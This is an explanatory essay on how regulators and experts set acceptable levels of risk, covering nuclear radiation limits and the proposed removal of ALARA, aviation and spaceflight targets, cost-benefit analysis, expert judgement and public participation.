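The British limits apply to individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a year. Societal risk is the chance that an accident kills many people at once. A plant that exposes each neighbour to a 1 in a million yearly risk of death meets the same individual standard whether it has 100 neighbours or 100,000, but the expected deaths are 1,000 times higher with 100,000.

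Two industries can also have the same expected deaths and individual risk but be very different. Suppose each exposes a million people. One kills ten of them every year in separate accidents. The other has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000. Each person's risk of being killed is 1 in 100,000 a year in both, but the second industry has a 74% chance of going 30 years without killing anybody.

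A regulator seems to have good reasons to be stricter with the second industry, and they don't require valuing its victims more highly. A thousand deaths in one town would also take away the doctors, employers and relatives whom the survivors depend on. The first industry also learns something from its accidents every year, while the second may learn nothing until the disaster. One can still argue for treating the two industries the same, because a death is no worse for the victim when others die the same day, and money spent on preventing a large accident could often have saved more people elsewhere.

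Some regulators put this extra strictness into a formula. They limit the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people to

C / N^a

where C sets the general level and a sets the aversion to large accidents. With a = 1, an accident that kills 1,000 must be 1,000 times rarer than one that kills a single person, so the expected deaths at the limit stay about the same. With a = 2, it must be a million times rarer. In 1984 Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that no formula of this kind works well, because the number of deaths is a poor guide to the harm an accident does. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it transformed the American nuclear industry.

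### What people already put up with

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out acceptable levels of risk from people's behaviour. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a roughly satisfactory balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. For each activity he estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit in money. He found that people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from equally beneficial ones imposed on them, such as electricity supply. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

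The distinction between chosen and imposed risks has held up better than the numbers. Other researchers soon got quite different results from the same data by making other reasonable assumptions. The distinction is still hard to apply to an activity like driving, which is hardly a free choice for someone who has no other way to get to work.

A more basic objection is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't afford to avoid it. In 1978 Fischhoff and several other psychologists asked a group of people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and most of these struck the group as too dangerous. The sample was small and not representative, but its answers are hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found a satisfactory balance. A regulator who uses Starr's method also risks making old injustices permanent, because if poor families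 have always lived next to the most dangerous factories, they will appear to accept the danger.

### Copying another field

A regulator can also match the risk in a comparable field. The NRC did this in 1991, when it set its dose limit for radiation workers so that their risk of dying of a cancer caused by the job was roughly the same as the risk of death in industries without radiation. The limit is 5 rem a year. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.62 rem a year from natural and human-made sources.)

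But the result depends on which workers a regulator compares. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026), the epidemiologist David Richardson says that receiving the full 5 rem every year of a career would raise a worker's lifetime cancer risk by about 20 percentage points. For other carcinogens, one US workplace agency aims for no more than one extra cancer per 10,000 workers, and another treats one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. Few radiation workers come near the limit, so the NRC's comparison may have been fair for the typical worker, but it is wrong for someone at the limit.

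Copied levels can also become outdated. While the NRC was finishing its 1991 rule, the international body whose advice it had mostly followed cut its recommended limit to an average of 2 rem a year, but the NRC kept its limit at 5 rem.

Some numbers spread between fields mainly because they are familiar. In the 1970s the FDA first proposed a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million as its cut-off for traces of animal drugs in meat, then adopted 1 in a million. The British "broadly acceptable" level is also 1 in a million, but per year, which makes it about 70 times higher over a lifetime. People who call 1 in a million the standard for negligible risk may mean either one.

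### Cost-benefit analysis

An economist would add safety measures until the next one costs more than the harm it prevents. The best delay in the earlier model follows the same rule. The rule requires a price for preventing a death, which economists usually infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

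US nuclear rules have a figure of this kind. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost, with person-rem being the total dose across everyone exposed. A filter that spared 1,000 neighbors 0.01 rem each per year would save 10 person-rem a year and be worth up to $52,000 a year. The NRC also estimates that receiving 0.1 rem every year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Over 70 years, that works out to about one death per 2,000 person-rem, so the $5,200 figure implies spending up to about $10 million to prevent a death. Unlike the British test, the US one doesn't multiply the benefit to favor safety.

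The main advantage of cost-benefit analysis is that anyone can see its assumptions and argue with them. Fischhoff's main criticism is that it usually adds up everyone's gains and losses without accounting for who gets which. A landfill that takes hazardous waste from a wide area may benefit many people slightly and badly harm the few who live beside it. Analysts often approve such a project if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if no compensation is paid.

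Fischhoff proposes instead that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Taken literally, this would let one neighbour who stood to lose block something that helps millions. The principle is more realistic because Fischhoff allows for compensation and describes it as the basis for a workable compromise. It seems more useful for identifying people who deserve compensation than for deciding how strong to build a tank.

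Medicines regulators come closest to judging options one by one, because they weigh each drug's harms against its benefits and set no fixed level of acceptable harm. Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight all use numbers to define acceptable risk.

### Aviation's one in a billion

US regulators limit the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. British authorities were the first to set numerical targets of this kind for airliners, because they worried that a growing number of critical systems would cause more accidents. American and European regulators later adopted the same reasoning.

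They started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, and the regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. An engineer working on one system can't tell whether the whole aircraft meets that target, so the regulators divided it up. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

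(1 / 1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

European guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If a new aircraft had 300 such possible failures and each just met the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the regulators intended.

The derivation uses a simple form of Starr's method, because the regulators treated the safety the industry had already achieved as the minimum for the future. They never asked passengers whether one accident per million hours was acceptable, and it probably wouldn't be today. The world's airliners now fly roughly 60 million hours a year. If system failures caused serious accidents as often as the original target allows, there would be about six a year from that cause alone. In recent years airliners have usually had only a handful of fatal accidents from all causes.

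Aviation's safety record is much better than its famous numerical limit requires, because manufacturers often beat the limit and because improvements in training, maintenance and air traffic control don't depend on it. The limit is still a useful design rule, since engineers can use it to decide which failures need backup systems, but it doesn't measure how much danger the public accepts.

### Nuclear power in the United States and Britain

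After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC spent several years deciding how safe reactors should be. Its commissioners, whom the president appoints, published their answer in 1986 after consulting the public. They wanted people who live near a reactor to bear no significant extra risk. They defined a significant risk of early death from a reactor accident as more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.

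At the time, an American had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal was a risk of at most 5 in 10 million a year for the average person living near a plant. A second goal limited the risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the ordinary cancer risk, or about 2 in a million a year. The commissioners chose 0.1%, rather than calculating it, because they thought it was low enough that neighbours would have no special reason for concern.

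Nobody can measure a risk this small directly, so NRC staff worked back to events inside the reactor. If a large, early release of radiation would give each close neighbour about a 3% chance of an early death, one such release every 100,000 reactor-years gives a yearly risk of 3 in 10 million, which is within the first goal. For damage to the reactor core, which usually has to happen before a large release, the staff use 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that France sets a figure ten times stricter for reactor failure. They also give a US limit of 1 in a million for large releases, which the commissioners suggested in 1986. The NRC adopted the American figures as goals, though the paper describes them as requirements, and a plant that misses a goal is not automatically breaking the law.

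If all of the roughly 94 US reactors only just met the core-damage figure, one would have a damaged core about every 106 years. The world's record is worse. Five cores have melted in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. Newer designs should do better, but the record is a good reason not to accept a calculated frequency without question.

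The 0.1% rule also allows more risk from reactors when the risk of dying in other accidents rises. Americans are now more likely to die in accidents than they were in 1986, mostly because of drug overdoses. If the NRC updated its calculation, reactors could be more dangerous and still meet the goal, even though an increase in overdoses is no reason to accept more danger from a reactor.

The British limits came from a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell, in England. Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, and the regulator did so in 1988. It set the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year, about the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations. It set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000, which was about the risk of dying on the roads. It chose 1 in a million as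 a level so low that people don't usually change their behaviour to avoid it.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Britain and the United States over acceptable risk to the public comes from comparing a maximum with a target. The British limit is 200 times the American goal of 5 in 10 million, but it is the most risk an operator may ever impose on the people most exposed, and even below it the operator must keep reducing the risk where practicable. The American goal applies to the average neighbour and covers only early deaths from accidents. If a British operator reduces the risk to 1 in a million, the difference shrinks to a factor of two.

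### Spaceflight

NASA accepts a much higher risk for its astronauts. It required the companies that fly them to the International Space Station to keep the chance of losing the crew below 1 in 270 for a mission of up to 210 days. Before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon capsule in 2020, NASA estimated the risk at 1 in 276. The space shuttle lost its crew on about 1 in 68 flights.

A 210-day mission lasts 5,040 hours, so a risk of 1 in 270 is about 0.7 per million hours, slightly less than the accident rate from which aviation regulators started. Per trip, the astronaut is in far more danger than an airline passenger. Starr measured risk by the hour, and his ranking of activities would have changed if he had measured it by the trip or the year.

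For each launch it licenses, the FAA limits any one bystander's chance of death or serious injury to 1 in a million, about 3,700 times lower than NASA's limit for the crew. The gap is about as large as Starr would have predicted. It is easy to defend because astronauts volunteer, understand the danger and want to go, while a person living under the flight path may get nothing from the launch.

The FAA also limits the total expected casualties among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. At that limit, 200 launches a year would injure or kill about one person every 50 years. Earlier rules, which followed the practice of military launch ranges, allowed 30 casualties per million launches from debris, 30 from toxic gas and 30 from blast. In 2016 the FAA replaced these limits with a single total of 100 per million, a round number slightly above their sum.

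The FAA sets no acceptable level of risk for private passengers on spaceflights. Congress has temporarily barred it from regulating their safety, so companies must instead tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent.

### Why the levels differ so much

To make the limits easier to compare, the table roughly converts each one into the yearly risk of death for a person exposed to the full amount it allows.

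| Person | Rule | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Astronaut on one mission a year | NASA crew-loss limit | 1 in 270 |
| US radiation worker | 5 rem a year | 1 in 400 |
| British neighbour of a nuclear plant | Upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| US neighbour of a nuclear plant, normal operation | 0.1 rem a year | 1 in 20,000 |
| Airline passenger flying 20 hours a year | Original target for aircraft systems | 1 in 500,000 |
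| US neighbour of a nuclear plant, early death from an accident | 1986 goal | 1 in 2 million |

The two radiation-dose figures use the NRC's cancer estimate, and the deaths would come years after the exposure. Almost nobody receives the full dose. Even so, the range is very wide, and only part of it has a good explanation. The astronaut chose the job, and rockets are very hard to make safer. The passenger benefits directly from flying, and there are well-tested ways to make aircraft safe. It is much harder to explain why the US Department of Energy limits its own radiation workers to 2 rem a year, as Pappas reports, when the NRC allows 5 and the radiation is equally harmful.

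Criteria for large accidents differ even more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, published levels range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Both ends have appeared in government policies for hazardous industrial plants. Hong Kong's limit uses the formula given earlier with C = 1/1,000 and a = 1, which gives 1 in a million. A Dutch policy of the late 1980s used the same C but a = 2, which gives 1 in a billion. The Dutch government also called any risk below a hundredth of its limit negligible, which puts the threshold for negligible risk at 1 in 100 billion.

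So a factor of 1,000 comes from different attitudes to large accidents, and the remaining 100 comes from comparing a maximum with a level that officials considered negligible. Hong Kong might have good reason to be less strict, since land is scarce there and keeping people far from industry is expensive. But that argument could support almost any value of C, and it doesn't explain why a should be 1 in one place and 2 in the other.

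### The US order on radiation limits

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider how it protects people from radiation. Existing rules set maximum doses and required companies to keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP. ALARA depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The order stated that these models "lack sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

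The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support, and it rejected a simple pass-or-fail limit for cancer risk for a similar reason. It cites a recent analysis suggesting that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the yearly limit for workers. The proposal would leave the ordinary dose limits unchanged, with exceptions allowed case by case, but would remove ALARA from the NRC's rules.

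Under the proposal, a company would not have to reduce a neighbour's radiation dose if the dose was already below 0.025 rem a year. Between 0.025 rem and the limit of 0.1 rem, the company could use a cost-benefit analysis to show that a further reduction wasn't worthwhile. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters it was "just removing the ambiguity".

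People's exposure could rise even if the limits stay the same, because ALARA has kept actual doses far below them. For example, the current objective for radioactive wastewater from power plants is 0.003 rem a year. By the NRC's cancer estimate, receiving that dose every year for life adds about a 1 in 9,500 chance of dying of cancer, compared with about 1 in 1,100 at 0.025 rem. Plants might keep their releases as low as they are now, but they would no longer be required to.

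The timing of the change was clearly political. In 2021 the NRC denied petitions to abolish ALARA and raise the public dose limits. Since then the White House's demands have changed, but the NRC's view of the linear model hardly has. The proposal cites an energy emergency and global competition in artificial intelligence as reasons for urgency, and neither affects how much cancer a given dose causes. Both could still affect what level of risk is acceptable, since the benefits of electricity count too, but the NRC would then need to show that the change will produce more electricity. It expects the change to save the whole industry only $9.53 million a year, and a single plant can cost more than $30 billion.

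But the complaint about ALARA is older than the order, and some independent specialists share it. The health physicist Emily Caffrey told Pappas that people drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost". The NRC found that companies varied widely in how much they would spend to avoid the same dose, and generally spent well above its benchmark. That money could probably have protected more people elsewhere. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, agrees in ANS's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* that companies have misinterpreted ALARA, but he approves of the principle, and he told Pappas he wasn't sure that doses would stay low without it. Former EPA officials are more critical of the proposal, and ask the NRC to start again or drop it in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection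 Framework* (2026).

By the NRC's figures, about 1,800 extra person-rem a year, valued at $5,200 each, would cancel out the industry's savings. Under the linear model, that much radiation would cause roughly one more cancer death a year. Workers at US reactors together already receive several thousand person-rem a year, so doses would have to rise noticeably before the change did more harm than good. Both the savings and the danger look small for the country as a whole, but the people who save the money are not the ones who would receive the extra radiation.

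The president's order required final rules by November 23, 2026, and in March the NRC said it was on schedule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). If the NRC adopts the rule as proposed, specialists at each plant will have less say over when a dose is low enough, because the NRC will have decided much of that in advance.

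## Should experts in the field set the level?

Some people think the experts in each field should decide how much risk is acceptable there. They argue that the right level depends on a technology's benefits, the alternatives to it, the ways it can fail and whether anyone can undo the damage, and that specialists know these things best.

Letting experts set the level has some appeal, because few airline passengers could say whether a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is strict or lax. Patients often ask a surgeon, "What would you do?", which calls for a judgement about values as well as facts. Asking can be sensible, because the surgeon has treated many patients and seen how they felt about their choices. But the patient can still refuse the operation, while someone who lives beside a chemical plant has no such choice.

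### Different levels for different fields

The right level of risk depends on facts about the technology. It makes sense to demand more certainty about a laboratory microbe than about a car's brakes, because an escaped microbe can't be recalled the way faulty brakes can.

Each field should not necessarily set its own price on a life. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and her colleagues collected cost estimates for about 500 life-saving measures in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At those prices, the money that saved one year of life through toxin control could have saved about 147 years through medicine. Some of the gap may be justified, since pollution also harms wildlife and affects people who didn't choose to be exposed. But a toxicologist setting limits for chemicals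 rarely has to consider how much life the same money could save in medicine.

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, used such inconsistencies to argue for more expert authority in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a lawsuit over a New Hampshire waste dump where the remaining clean-up would cost $9.3 million. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days. Breyer blamed a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to pass rigid laws, and regulators' cautious reactions then add to the alarm.

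Breyer's remedy was a small group of civil servants with experience in several agencies and the authority to move effort towards the largest risks. They would be experts in comparing risks across fields, so his evidence supports giving some experts more power, but it is a poor argument for letting each field set its own level.

### How well specialists judge rare disasters

Specialists know more than outsiders about how a machine usually behaves, but their advantage shrinks when they have to estimate the chance of a disaster that none of them has seen. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group's diagram left out the branches for the ignition,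 the starting system and mischief. That group should have put 46.8% under "other" to cover the missing causes, but its estimate was only about double the first group's.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. The diagram was a simple fault tree, like the ones nuclear engineers use. If engineers leave a cause out of one, they will underestimate the risk, and the diagram may still look complete to them.

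Slovic and colleagues also described a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. Reviewers of a large American study of reactor accidents were certain that the study understated its uncertainty, though they couldn't say by how much.

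Most of this evidence is old, and the embankment study was tiny. Experts can also judge uncertainty very well when they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results. Weather forecasters do both, and when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70% of those days. Someone who estimates the chance of a reactor meltdown may never learn whether the estimate was any good. So an engineer's record on ordinary breakdowns is weak evidence of how well the same engineer can judge the risk of a once-in-a-million-years accident.

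Skill at building something is also different from skill at judging its safety. Builders know where they cut corners and which parts gave trouble, which an outside inspector may never find out. But they tend to test for failures they thought of during design, and they may struggle to believe that years of their work produced something dangerous. The space shuttle's engineers and managers gave estimates of its risk that differed by a factor of 1,000.

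A disaster also usually involves more than one kind of knowledge. The number of people a reactor accident would kill depends on the wind, the roads out of town and the local hospitals, and a nuclear engineer may know little about any of them. In *Risk*, a guide to public controversies, Fischhoff points out that even the most accomplished scientists are lay people outside their specialty, and that experts tend to exaggerate how central their own part of a problem is.

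An engineer is still a better judge of a dam than a passer-by. But this suggests that the people who estimate the danger should include safety specialists who didn't build the dam, and that they should report a wide range when the evidence is thin.

### Value judgements inside science

Even a perfect estimate of a risk would not settle whether to accept it. Fischhoff and colleagues argued in their 1980 report that the choice of method for setting acceptable risk is political, because it affects who has power and which harms count. If a government relies on professional judgement, for example, it gives the profession's view of a reasonable cost more weight than the view of people living near the hazard.

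Some philosophers go further and argue that scientists can't avoid value judgements even when they stick to the facts. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Being 99% sure may be plenty for accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound, but far too little for accepting that a drug about to be given to 10,000 patients contains no lethal dose of poison. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, a term that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, traces to Carl Hempel.

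One objection is that scientists could report a probability and let others decide what to do. Richard Jeffrey defended a view of this kind in his reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He stressed that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes, so a scientist can't know how serious a mistake would be. For example, a finding about an alloy's strength might be used to design a toy or a jet engine.

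Rudner had already answered the objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. This seems correct, but it proves less than he wanted. A scientist who reports a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 had to decide when to stop checking, but has left somebody else most of the decision about whether to accept that risk.

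Heather Douglas has done the most to revive Rudner's argument. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and related work, she allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not what the scientist concludes from it. An engineer may order more tests because a crack could kill people, but may not report a smaller crack because the project is important. In her best-known example, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Someone who worries more about missing a carcinogen than about restricting a harmless chemical has a reason to count the doubtful cases.

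This makes it impossible to separate facts from values completely. Experts' estimates depend partly on value judgements, but their critics can't leave all of those judgements to the public, because there are too many doubtful slides to hold a public meeting about each one. A practical compromise is for experts to say which way they leaned in doubtful cases and how much the estimate would change if they had leaned the other way.

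### What lay people get wrong and what they notice

The case for experts is stronger because the public judges risks poorly. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, how many people died of various causes. Respondents thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers the researchers examined had similar biases, running about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

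The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks strong emotions can make people ignore probability almost entirely. Someone who vividly imagines a child dying of cancer may demand the same protection whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. Sunstein wants regulators to rely on cost-benefit analysis partly to resist this pressure. Publicity can have the same effect. Researchers who raised hypothetical dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s first won praise for their sense of responsibility, then regretted speaking out as frightening stories filled the public debate. That experience gives experts a reason to keep their doubts private, which is bad for everyone who relies on them.

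Lay people consider more than the number of deaths when they judge risk. In a study published in 1979, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how experts and lay people rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of deaths per year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30. They thought it killed fewer people in an average year than any of the others, but they expected a bad year to be far worse.

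Later studies found that people want more safety when a danger is unfamiliar, imposed on them, poorly understood by scientists or especially dreadful. Regulators can accept some of these concerns as reasonable without accepting all of them. A poorly understood technology is more likely to produce nasty surprises, so a larger safety margin makes sense. It is harder to decide whether dread should count. Fischhoff points out that dread lowers people's quality of life and might deserve compensation, but that one could also say a technology isn't responsible for how people feel about it.

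He also warns against assuming that people who protest about a tiny risk have misunderstood the numbers. They may distrust the experts who produced the numbers, or object to how officials have treated them, and talk about risk because officials won't listen to any other complaint. Officials should respond differently to a resident who can't stop a landfill than to one who wrongly thinks homicide kills more people than strokes.

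### Consent and fairness

Experts who know exactly how much danger a person faces may still have no right to impose it. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that people who face a technological risk have a claim to informed consent, much as patients do. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation is safe. In her view, a company needs more than an expert's assurance that the danger is small before it exposes a town to a toxic chemical.

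Taken strictly, this principle would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk, and one objector could ground every aircraft that might fall on their house. Another philosopher, Sven Ove Hansson, offers a more workable version, in which everyone starts with a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from ambulances, buses and deliveries.

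Hansson's test works less well when somebody has to decide whether a system is fair. A factory owner may say that the neighbours gain from lower taxes and cheaper goods, while the neighbours say that people in richer districts get the same goods without the fumes. An engineer can help measure the fumes and an economist the gains, but neither has special authority on how much inequality the neighbours should put up with. This seems to me the most serious problem for the claim that whoever knows the facts best should set the acceptable level of risk.

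### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that released enough heat to fuse the nitrogen around them, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Another of the physicists, Hans Bethe, did the calculation and found the idea "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

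The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the hot air lost energy as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide, which greatly exaggerated the danger, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Heating a large enough ball of air to the temperature where the margin was smallest would have required completely fissioning more than a million kilograms of material, whereas the first atomic bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram.

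The three physicists conceded that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and wanted further work. They didn't estimate a probability, and Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in their report from which anyone could derive one. The first test took place on July 16, 1945, and the report is dated more than a year later, so it shows how strong the physics was but not exactly what the scientists relied on that morning. Bethe said that Konopinski had already done much better calculations than his own and that the question was settled before the test.

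The figure of three in a million comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after interviewing Compton. Accounts of the number differ. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* presents three in a million as a limit that Compton set beforehand, while Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times lower.

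Bethe also gave two explanations. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent suspects Compton did say it, since Compton never corrected the article. Whoever is right, no known calculation supports the number, and it is poor evidence of what risk anyone accepted in 1945. Bethe also said that Compton never saw his calculations, which may explain why Compton kept worrying.

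On the physics, the episode strongly favours the experts. They themselves raised the possibility that a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire, and they correctly calculated that it wouldn't. A public debate would have added nothing to the calculation and might have stopped the test over a danger that didn't exist. The public was still worrying about it decades later. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that even Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility, although Germany gave up on a bomb mostly for practical reasons.

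But experts can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of 1 in a billion but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times the calculated figure.

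The case gives much less support to letting experts decide what risk to accept. Rudner wondered in 1953 how certain the scientists had needed to be, and whether they had consciously considered the question. If the risk had been three in a million, the expected number of deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive would have been about 6,900. The war was killing well over 20,000 people a day on average, so someone who counted only living people might have accepted that risk to end it a day sooner. Someone who also counted future generations would probably have refused. A farmer in a neutral country, with less to gain from an Allied victory, might also have refused. Knowing how nitrogen nuclei behave doesn't help anyone choose between these views.

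The physicists faced a real danger when they built the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Compton approved the experiment although he knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster. He didn't ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, because he thought he shouldn't ask a lawyer to judge nuclear physics. He later admitted that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no.

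That admission undermines the reason Compton gave. If physics had been the only issue, Hutchins could have taken Compton's word and agreed. Compton expected a refusal because Hutchins would have cared more than he did about a small chance of disaster on campus. Compton may still have been right to go ahead, since he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But he treated a disagreement about values as ignorance of physics, and the people of Chicago bore the risk without knowing about it.

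### Physicists judging their own experiments

Around 2000, physicists had to answer a similar question about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Critics feared it might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. The theoretical arguments against this were strong, and Kent accepts that the true risk may well have been zero. Two groups of physicists also used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate upper limits on the risk.

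One group put the chance of the collider destroying the Earth during its ten planned years below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as that limit, the chance of disaster over 500 million years would be 63%. The other group at first said that even a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent criticised the paper, the group withdrew the comment and said it wasn't trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

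Kent compares the collider with British rules for nuclear waste. He reads the rules as forbidding more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. To be equally strict about a risk of killing everyone, a regulator would have to keep it below about 1 in 10^15 a year, even without counting future generations. The comparison is weakened, as Kent partly concedes, because it ignores the benefits of the experiment and because the waste rules may have been wrong. But it does show that the physicists hadn't compared their idea of a comfortable margin with anyone else's.

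The same thing happened with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses two physicists who concluded that it posed "no risk of any significance". How much risk counts as significant is a value judgement, and a particle physicist who wants the results may judge it differently from someone who doesn't. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that after a talk by the CERN theorist John Ellis, a colleague said Ellis had "very wisely" avoided the word "probability". By presenting the question as whether there was any risk at all, physicists could avoid discussing how much risk was acceptable.

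One can sympathise with them, since newspapers might have reported a limit of 1 in 50 million as the actual chance of doomsday. A physicist with private doubts also had little reason to speak up, because nobody could ever prove a warning right if the experiment never ran. Kent wants people to agree on an acceptable limit well before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and wants experts with no stake in that experiment to take part. This would use the experts' knowledge while making it harder for them to fit the limit to the result.

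### Letting the people affected take part

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council proposed that analysts estimate the risks, while officials, specialists and affected people deliberate about what the estimates should cover and how to interpret them. The deliberation would start before the analysis, because even an accurate estimate is of little use if it addresses the wrong question. The book's second chapter, *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, gives several examples of how an analysis can address the wrong question.

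In Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor and mostly Black industrial city, a company wanted to build a plant to clean contaminated soil. State officials offered to calculate how much the plant would add to residents' health risks. But Chester already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several toxic sites, and residents thought it unfair to add another hazard. Their questions led the federal Environmental Protection Agency to study all the city's pollution together. This was also better science, because people already exposed to pollutants may be more easily harmed by a new one.

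Analysts can also leave out a harm because it isn't medical. In 1987 two men in Brazil broke open a capsule of radioactive caesium, and the contamination killed four people. The accident would look small if analysts counted only deaths, but the cleanup cost $20 million and the wholesale value of the whole state's farm produce fell by half, which hurt farmers who had never been near the capsule.

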